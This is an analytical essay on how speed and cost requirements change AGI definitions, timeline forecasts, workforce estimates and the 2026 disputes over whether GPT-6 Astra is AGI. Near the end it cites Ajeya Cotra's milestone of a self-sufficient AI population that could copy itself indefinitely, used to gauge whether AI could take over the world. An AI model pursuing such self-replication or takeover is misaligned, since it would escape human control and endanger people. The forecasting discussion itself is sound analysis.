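Changing the milestone therefore lowered the requirement from roughly the fast and cheap system to roughly the matched one. With Lifland's estimates, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and December 2031 for the superhuman coder in a single run. The difference of about a year only roughly measures the effect of the change, because the 2030 date is the median of many simulations, while the 2031 date comes from one run with middle estimates.

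The same article shows that a forecast can move by years without any change in how fast or cheap a superhuman coder must be. With middle estimates and shrinking doubling times, the original model dated the superhuman coder to January 2027, almost five years earlier than the new one. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the change to a smaller benefit from AI doing research before it can fully automate coding. It attributes the rest to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow.

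A reader of the AI Futures Project's 2026 update objected that the layoff test is ambiguous, because no company faces the choice and losing all its engineers could do anything from ruining it to saving it money. The project accepted the criticism but said the alternatives it had considered seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. That would be easier to observe, but high spending could also mean the AI was expensive.

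### Multiples that are not requirements

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added another way for the model to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. It uses "coding uplift", how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 times in mid-2026 and guessed that the automated coder would arrive when it reached about 20 times, compared with 32 times in the full model.

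These figures resemble the old requirement to be 30 times faster, but they are estimates of conditions when the automated coder arrives, not part of its definition. An AI that could replace the engineers would still qualify if the uplift were tenfold.

The simple version of the calculation assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median was every five months:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

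This gives a date around May 2028. Using 32 times instead of 20 would push the date about four months later. Methods based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, although the same people chose the estimates for all three.

### The latest dates

Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December 2025 and April 2026. Using middle estimates, the April model gave June 2028 for Kokotajlo and November 2029 for Lifland. Lifland attributed four months of this difference to how quickly they thought time horizons were doubling. Nearly all the rest came from the time horizon they thought an automated coder would need, which was 1 year for Kokotajlo and 125 years for Lifland. They used the same milestone but disagreed about how a score on METR's tasks translates into real work.

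The August update made the dates slightly earlier. It also stated clearly, for the first time, that the dates assume AI progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. Under that condition, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The December 2025 model also required such a system to qualify as an automated coder. If that is still true, the forecast implies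 that an automated coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

This is a large change to base on one report, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

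### Transformative AGI by 2043

Speed and cost can matter far more when the target is much stricter. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. It lists ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

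| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| A massive increase in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
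| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The $25 limit is the requirement least likely to be met. Without it, the total would be about 2.5%. Also removing the requirement for more chip and power production would raise the total to 5.4%, and then removing the robot requirement would raise it to 9%. These figures assume that the other probabilities stay the same, which may not be true. For example, companies might build fewer chips if AGI were too expensive to use.

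A long list of requirements also easily produces a low overall probability. Even if each of the ten had a 79% chance, the chance of all ten would be only about 10%.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, objected that the estimate is for AGI's widespread deployment, not its first demonstration in a laboratory. A company could demonstrate a system that does any office job for $25 an hour years before there are enough chips to run millions of copies or enough robots for physical work. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own figures, AGI by 2043 is more than 20 times as likely without the price, quantity and robot requirements. The objection doesn't show that 0.4% is wrong for their target, but it means the figure doesn't estimate the chance that someone will build AGI by 2043.

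The objection applies most clearly to the number of chips and robots. That number depends on investment and construction, so predicting it is closer to predicting adoption. A single laboratory system, however, could meet the $25 limit.

### Why the cost condition matters so much more in one forecast

In *AI 2027*'s model, speed and cost account for roughly 5% to 18% of the estimated progress still needed. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, the condition on running cost alone cuts the probability by a factor of six. These figures measure different things. A delay of a few months hardly changes a median date, but it can greatly reduce the chance of meeting a fixed deadline if the technology was only just going to arrive in time.

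The forecasts also start from different assumptions about price. Lifland and Jurkovic started with AI that was already cheaper than people at the tasks METR tested, and needed it to become only a few times cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to estimate the price of a machine that could do almost every job, with no comparable system to measure.

Price trends since then suggest that 16% is too low if the necessary ability arrives early enough. If the costly system appeared at the start of 2035 and its price fell fivefold a year, it would drop from $5 million an hour, 100,000 times a professional's $50, to $25 in about 7.6 years, just before the 2043 deadline. If the system appeared in 2040, or if prices stopped falling so quickly, it would miss the deadline by years. Robots could also keep the cost of physical work above $25 an hour, because cheaper computation doesn't make motors, batteries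 or repairs cheaper at the same rate.

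## Predicted impact: how much work a budget buys

A price limit may move the predicted date of strong AI by only a few months or years, but it can change the predicted effects by a factor of thousands. Suppose two people both expect strong AI in 2035. One means a machine that can do whatever a professional can do at any cost, something like the costly system, and expects a scientific sensation that hardly anyone can afford to use. The other pictures the fast and cheap system and expects the equivalent of millions of new workers.

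The table shows what $10 billion a year would buy if a professional costs $100,000 a year and each professional and each copy of an AI works 2,000 hours a year. It also includes a version of the matched system that costs five times as much as a human, the most that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows.

| System | Cost of one professional's yearly output | Copies running | Total output, in professionals | Time for one copy to do a one-year project |
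|---|---|---|---|---|
| The costly | $10 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| The matched, at five times human cost | $500,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 year |
| The slow | $100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | 100 years |
| The matched | $100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 year |
| The fast and cheap | About $3,300 | 100,000 | 3 million | 12 days |

The narrow research system would produce as much as the fast and cheap one, but only in AI research.

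If the definition requires only breadth, all five rows count as strong AI. A forecast of "strong AI by 2035" could then mean that $10 billion will buy the work of one person or of 3 million. This gap shrinks as prices fall. If the costly system's price fell as fast as recent AI prices have, it would match a professional's wage within about five to seven years, and the two forecasters would disagree much less about 2045 than about 2036.

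Some economic models use separate variables for the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it can do. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI affects growth, distinguishes the share of tasks AI can do from the number of "digital workers" available to do them. For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines "capability" as the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and "efficiency" as how much of an automated task one unit of computing power gets done. The costly system has the highest possible capability and almost no efficiency. A definition based on breadth alone specifies capability but not efficiency.

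### What speed adds

A total measured in professionals doesn't determine how soon a particular project will finish. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a professional a year and depends on the one before. The matched system would need ten years, whether its owner runs one copy or 100,000. The fast and cheap system would need four months, and the slow system a thousand years.

For $300 billion a year, the matched system would do as much work as the fast and cheap system does for $10 billion, but the project would still take ten years.

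Few real projects are purely sequential, and Amdahl's law gives the time saved when copies can share part of the work. But Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can usefully share that part. He gives the example of a team trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, usually over several rounds.

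In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the number of researchers or the number that current tools and organisation can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Suppose a problem can be split into only 10,000 pieces that researchers could work on at once. Then 90,000 of the matched system's 100,000 copies would have nothing useful to do. The fast and cheap system could also use only 10,000 copies, but they would do the work of 300,000 people.

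Trammell doesn't claim to know where the limit is. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records instantly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, any forecast that treats a million AI researchers as a million times as useful as one rests on an untested assumption.

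### A trillion machines at five cents an hour

People have long argued about whether the sheer number of AGIs would make them important. In an old internet forum exchange, one participant considered the objection that AGI won't be a big deal because Earth already has six billion general intelligences, meaning people. The participant replied that AGI could provide six trillion more, or a thousand unpaid workers for every person.

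An objector answered that such workers would not be free, because electricity for even one trillion computers, at 100 watts each, would cost upwards of $50 billion an hour. That is about five cents an hour for each machine, a thousandth of what the professional costs. The estimate is also too high, since running a 100-watt computer for an hour costs about one cent at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If each machine could do a person's work, even the objector's figure would mean that the work was very cheap.

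However, the sum leaves out several things that determine whether AGI would be cheap:

- **The power that a human-level machine needs.** The objector later put the brain's computing power at 38 quadrillion calculations a second or more, and the best computers of the time at about 2 billion a second per watt. A machine that matched the brain would then draw 19 megawatts, not 100 watts, and its electricity would cost $1,900 an hour.
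- **The price of the hardware.** The objector estimated just under $70 million per machine. Spread over five years of continuous use, that adds about $1,600 an hour and brings the total to 70 times the professional's pay.
- **How much work the machine does in an hour.** Five cents buys an hour of running time. If the machine worked as slowly as the slow system, an hour's worth of human work would cost $5.
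- **The supply of electricity.** A trillion 100-watt machines would use nearly 30 times as much electricity as the world generates, so nobody could buy that much at today's price. A billion of them would need only about 3%.

Chips have improved enormously since that exchange, so the objector's estimates of power and hardware are far out of date. Even at the time, the objector conceded that better transistors might solve the power problem. But the two sides were discussing machines at different prices. That the world already has billions of minds is a good objection to a system that adds one more for $10 billion a year, but a poor one to machines that cost five cents an hour.

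### Forecasts that give numbers and speeds

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoids this confusion by stating how many copies he expects and how fast they would run. He defines "powerful AI" as a system with roughly these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.
- It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving instructions to people and controlling laboratory equipment.
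- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at about 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition has no price limit, but the number of copies implies one. Suppose the computers cost $10 billion a year. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, so one person's yearly output would cost $1,000, less than a third of the cost with the fast and cheap system. At a hundred times human speed, it would cost $100. Accepting his date for powerful AI therefore also means accepting that it will be abundant.

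Amodei bases his speed range on the AI systems available when he wrote the essay, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. These speeds are weaker evidence of how quickly AI systems would finish a job, which may include mistakes, retries and waiting. Amodei does allow for waiting. He notes that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and that many experiments have to be done in sequence, so a cure for cancer may take some minimum time however intelligent the researchers are.

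Because of such limits, Amodei rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. People can accept all of his definition and still hold either view, so agreeing on speed and numbers doesn't settle the argument about effects. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought powerful AI might arrive within one to two years and compared it to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

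AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. The multiple of 50 depends on the assumed speed of human thought. The forecast equates it with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks ten words a second. Epoch AI's researchers assume 380 words a minute, or about 6.3 a second, which would make the same AI 79 times as fast as a person.

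### Estimates of the AI workforce

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could already run. They estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, and divided this by the number of tokens that corresponds to a day of human work. They tried two values for that number and compared the results with those of an older method based on the computing power of the brain.

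| Assumption about human work | Workers that OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| A person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, each worth one GPT-5 token | About 80 million |
| GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's worth of METR's software tasks | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| A brain performs about a quadrillion calculations a second | About 100,000 |

The highest figure is 800 times the lowest, although all three describe roughly the same computers. Denain and colleagues combined the two token-based methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could do in 2025, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people. But it gives a rough idea of how many AI workers there would be if an AI with GPT-5's running cost suddenly acquired the full range of human abilities.

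According to Epoch AI, which published the estimate, 7 million workers would be too few to cause explosive economic growth even if they could do every job, because the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. They would matter far more in a small field such as AI, where the leading companies had only about 10,000 employees between them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also predicts that automated AI researchers will outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude soon after AI can do the job.

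A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole industry, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They used the projected supply of the special memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips it would allow between 2025 and 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, they estimated that 33 million to 171 million agents would be running at once on the most capable models.

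An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. Li and Bye therefore equate these agents with 140 million to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers.

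These comparisons count hours rather than work done, so a copy of the slow system counts as much as a copy of the fast and cheap one, which does 3,000 times as much in an hour. Li and Bye point out that real agents can be much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies, so the figures could understate or overstate useful output.

There also may not be enough demand for all these agents. Selling even a fifth of the computing power at current prices would require customers to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. Either demand will have to grow even faster, prices will fall, or companies will use many of the chips for something else.

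The number of possible AI workers also changes quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, the capacity would grow 21-fold in two years. If two people predict that the same kind of AI will arrive, but two years apart, the later forecast could imply a much larger workforce at arrival, unless the later AI needs correspondingly more computing power.

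### Effects that require cheap AI

AI can push down wages only if employers can afford it. An employer who could use either a person or an AI would pay the person no more than the AI costs for the same work. With the costly system, that limit is $5 million an hour, so nobody's pay changes. The matched system would stop a professional's pay from rising above $50 an hour, and the fast and cheap system would lower the limit to about $1.67 an hour.

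People could still earn more than that if there weren't enough AI to meet demand. Amodei appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. He argues that people will keep some work even if AI is better at everything, as long as AI remains expensive or inefficient at some tasks.

For example, suppose that in one hour an AI can do either 30 hours' worth of engineering or 10 hours' worth of bookkeeping. Using it for an hour's worth of bookkeeping means giving up three hours' worth of engineering. If engineering sells for $50 an hour, a human bookkeeper is worth hiring at up to $150 an hour. But if AI becomes so plentiful that engineering sells for $1 an hour, the bookkeeper can earn at most $3. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to sell, but they may not earn enough from it to live on. Amodei also thinks AI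 will eventually become too capable and cheap for the argument to protect workers.

Economic growth depends on cheap AI for a similar reason. According to Epoch AI, the main argument for explosive growth is that a shortage of workers holds the economy back, and companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. Spending $1 trillion a year on the fast and cheap system would add the equivalent of 300 million workers to a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. After four doublings, AI would do more work than all the people in the world. The same $1 trillion would buy the output of only 10 million workers from the matched system and 100 workers from the costly one.

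### What one expensive system could do

Some effects don't depend on large numbers, because a new idea has to be found only once and then everyone can use it. Trammell makes this point to explain why a second copy of the same blueprint is worthless, but it also means the first copy can be very valuable.

Amodei estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of its progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. His example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If they lacked only insight, one brilliant machine might have supplied it decades earlier, and $10 billion could have been a good price.

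But the costly system as defined only matches a professional, and for $10 billion its owner could hire 100,000 professionals. It would make a decisive discovery only if it were much better than people at something relevant, which is likely for the first real AGI but not part of the definition. More insight also doesn't always help. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them, so a cleverer physicist might still have to wait for a bigger accelerator. He also expects rapid progress in biology partly because most major discoveries don't depend on one another. That favors having many geniuses rather than one, because they could pursue different discoveries at once.

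Security harms also differ in how much work they need. Defrauding a million people individually, with an hour of conversation each, would cost a criminal about $1.7 million with the fast and cheap system, $50 million with the matched system and $5 trillion with the costly one. Designing a new weapon or finding a way into a military network might take only a few years of expert work. A high price limits who can cause harms of this second kind, since a government could pay $10 billion but a criminal gang could not. The price offers less protection once someone has worked out an attack, because ordinary software can then repeat it. As with discoveries, a government would gain little from the costly system unless the system could do something that the government's own experts couldn't, or wouldn't.

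Someone worried about a new kind of weapon should therefore ask when any government could build a system that surpasses its experts in the relevant field, no matter how expensive or narrow the system is.

### Transformative AI

Another approach is to define AI by its effects. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. (The "transformative AGI" in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast is different, because they defined it by ability and price.)

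This definition doesn't need limits for speed and cost, because a system that is too slow or expensive to change much isn't transformative. It also doesn't require breadth. The narrow research system would qualify if it led to a revolution in technology, and so might a collection of specialised programs that no one would call general.

The disadvantage is that the date then depends on adoption. Suppose engineers build the fast and cheap system in 2035. If governments forbid businesses to use it until 2050, transformative AI arrives at least 15 years later than if businesses start using it at once, even though the system is the same. Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies that worked but had much less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. Anyone who compares a forecast of transformative AI with one for HLMI, which concerns only feasibility, may therefore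 attribute a difference in dates to views about the technology when it comes from views about government policy.

Some people avoid this by requiring only that the AI *could* transform the world. Price still matters under this definition, because whether the costly system could do so depends on how much people would spend on it and whether it might make a discovery worth the expense.

Defining strong AI by its effects also has the same drawback as building self-improvement into the term. It makes "Strong AI will transform the economy" true by definition. An economist who expects AI to do all human work without much effect on growth could then no longer use the term to disagree with one who expects explosive growth.

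## Claims that AGI has arrived, and proposals to drop the single threshold

In 2026 several prominent people claimed that AGI already existed, while others looked at the same AI systems and denied it. They disagreed partly about what the systems could do and partly about what a system must do to count as AGI. Many of these arguments start from the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

### What OpenAI's charter leaves open

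The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements: breadth across many kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without a person directing every step. The definition doesn't mention speed or cost.

Whether speed and price matter therefore depends on what "outperform" means. If it means doing better work, a slightly improved version of the costly system would be AGI despite its price. The fast and cheap system would not be, because its work is only as good as a professional's. If "outperform" means doing better for the money, only the fast and cheap system would be AGI.

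"Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of what employers pay for. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the last. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Like Nilsson's employment test, the test implies a minimum speed. But it doesn't limit running cost, because a developer could pay $10 billion a year to run the costly system and still offer its services for an ordinary salary.

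Weighting work by money can also cause an AI that met the AGI threshold to fall below it later. Suppose AI can do work that accounts for 60% of all wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. If other wages stay the same, that work now makes up only 13% of the total (6 / 46), so the same AI no longer meets the threshold. Using the wages of a fixed year would avoid this.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

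Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She wrote that Opus 4.5 still couldn't do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She argued that AI agents could beat human experts at one-off tasks but were worse at long, open-ended projects because they lacked flexible long-term memory and didn't learn well on the job.

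The vending machine is a good counterexample to a definition that requires AI to match people at virtually all mental tasks, such as the one Cotra quotes from Wikipedia. It is a weaker counterexample to the charter's definition, which requires only "most" work. Under the charter, the dispute depends on how much paid work requires memory and learning over weeks or months. If most of it does, Cotra's wider point about long projects would show that Ball was wrong.

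Her objection was about breadth and autonomy, not speed or price. She also thought the argument wasn't very important, because "AGI" is so vague that people can easily weaken its definition.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

A larger dispute followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said earlier that year that the company was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to have uneven abilities but to handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

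Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying at the launch, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials that it did. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

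It isn't clear which definition Brockman had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used "systems generally smarter than humans" and attributes this phrase to the charter. But the charter's definition includes autonomy and economic value, which the phrase leaves out.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He didn't define AGI, but when he had also said in March that it existed, he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). A short-lived viral app would have been enough, and Huang gave 100,000 such AI agents no chance of building another Nvidia. This test requires only one commercial success, so a specialised program could pass it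 without being broadly capable. The costly system would struggle to pass, because it costs $10 billion a year to run, ten times the required value of the company.

Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia supplied the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make him wrong.

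Gary Marcus denied that Astra was AGI. On launch day, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. After Huang's post, Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus also said Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition of AGI.

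In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester accused Marcus of unfairly changing his standard for AGI. It points out that he had helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, but was now using the ten requirements from his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Roytburg's examples from the list partly support this criticism. Very few educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, but most can laugh at the right moments in a film and many can master a new video game within hours, so failing at those two tasks would count against Astra under the Hendrycks definition too.

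ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, because the games in ARC Prize's test are much simpler than the real world. It expects a future AGI to solve them even with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short with that harness. Someone who regards the memory software as part of the AI would not accept the requirement to use the standard harness.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that nobody had achieved AGI. He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

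| Person or group | Verdict | Main requirement | Factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Personally thinks it is AGI | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | How much of this work can Astra finish? |
| Huang | AGI | None given in September; a $1 billion company in March | Can an AI create such a company? |
| Marcus | Not AGI | Ten demanding abilities | How well does Astra handle open-ended work? |
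| ARC Prize | Does not claim that it is AGI | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Does success in closed games carry over to real work? |
| Halperin | Not AGI | Matching a well-educated adult | How much supervision does AI need? |

None of the five based a verdict on speed or running cost. For Astra, the disputed requirements were breadth, autonomy and learning.

OpenAI's own results are relevant to the first two. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra succeeded at 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows, Astra scored 41.4%. These results show clear progress, but they don't support the claim that Astra could do most office work alone, unless the tests are much harder than ordinary jobs.

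Halperin also suggests looking for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise them by about one point. He found no sign of an AI-driven surge in growth after Astra's launch. But this tests what investors expect AI to do to the economy, not whether an AI has human abilities, so the costly system could exist without affecting interest rates.

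OpenAI has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz still treated it as uncertain whether AI capable of all remote work would arrive within a year.

### A poll with a loose definition

In the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already existed. Even if the poll had been a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could easily have been from 14% to 30%. The respondents also worked in different areas of AI, and Playtech notes that the results don't represent a scientific consensus.

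The larger problem is that the poll's definition required only "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, so a researcher who thinks Astra can do half of all intellectual tasks could reasonably answer yes or no. The 23 may think more highly of current AI than their colleagues do, or they may read the definition more loosely.

Slightly more respondents, 26.2%, said that AI could already improve itself with little human help. Some of them must have thought that self-improvement existed but AGI didn't, which makes sense only if self-improvement doesn't require AGI. About half of all respondents thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

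### What depended on the word for OpenAI and Microsoft

The definition also had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, because their agreement excluded Microsoft from benefiting from OpenAI's work on AGI. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite, OpenAI had to generate $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI.

Profit is a poor measure of ability. A specialised chatbot could pass the test if it made a profit of $100 on each of a billion customers. The matched system can do everything a professional can, but it might never pass. Running it costs as much as a professional earns, and employers have no reason to pay more than that, so its owner would make no profit.

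The fast and cheap system could pass the profit test quickly. It does an hour of a professional's work for about $1.67. If its owner charged $25, half the human wage, the profit would be about $23 an hour. Total profit would reach $100 billion once the system had done as much work as about 2.1 million professionals do in a year. The test therefore includes speed and cost indirectly, but it also depends on prices, competition and the number of customers.

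In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify a declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. But experts who disagree about what AGI means could examine the same system and reach different verdicts, as Marcus and Brockman did. Fletcher and Khan also warn that a contractual threshold can reward companies for delaying a declaration or keeping the definition vague.

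In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27%.

### The case against a single threshold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no particular level of AI ability will cause sudden economic effects. After an ability appears, companies still need to build useful products and customers need to change how they work, which can take many years. On this view, an announcement that AGI had arrived would do little to help businesses or governments decide what to do next.

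The argument is strongest for industries such as medicine, where adoption is slow, and weaker for AI research. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are already trying to automate their own research. If she is right, AI that reached a particular level of ability could have large effects in that industry long before it did elsewhere.

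Cotra recommends choosing different milestones for different purposes. She wants to know whether AI could take over the world, so she proposes a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, with their robots, factories and power plants, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this forecast absurd, which suggests that agreement about "AGI" can hide deep disagreement about the future.

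Her milestone also limits running cost, although it includes no specific price. At $100,000 per professional, the costly system's $10 billion upkeep would pay for the work of 100,000 people, but the system does the work of only one, so a population of such systems couldn't maintain itself. The matched system would roughly break even, with nothing left to make copies, while the fast and cheap system would produce about 30 times what it used. These comparisons are rough because prices reflect profits and scarce materials as well as labour.

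However, Cotra's milestone depends on adoption. AI might be able to run every power plant while people still do the job, and then the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient. She considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain soon after they can. Someone who expects a long delay would need a separate forecast of what AI is able to do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that more evidence about AI won't settle the meaning of AGI, because the rival definitions measure different things. It proposes judging each definition by scoring it on five criteria and by asking who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it.

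As a demonstration, it takes the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it compares the verdicts of several kinds of definition:

| What the definition measures | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can support the claim |
| Levels of performance and generality | Does not support it |
| A profile of human mental abilities | Does not support it |
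| Efficiency in learning new skills | Does not support it |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |

A sixth position gives no yes-or-no answer. One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other people might reach different verdicts. But the disagreement between definitions doesn't depend much on the exact scores, and it resembles the later dispute over Astra.

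### Why forecasters still need shared thresholds

The main argument for keeping a threshold is that forecasts are hard to check without one. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for specific, measurable predictions and tracks their accuracy, according to Insider.gr. Marcus and Brundage wrote down the criteria for their bet, which they made at odds of 10 to 1. A person who stakes $10 to win $1 needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so the odds are also a measure of that person's confidence.

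A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

Score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose Ann gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2030 and Ben gives 20%. Ann means human-level AI at any cost, and Ben means human-level AI that costs no more than a person. If only the more expensive system exists in 2030, Ann's event has happened and Ben's hasn't, so both score 0.04. We can't tell from these scores who understood AI better, because Ann and Ben forecast different events.

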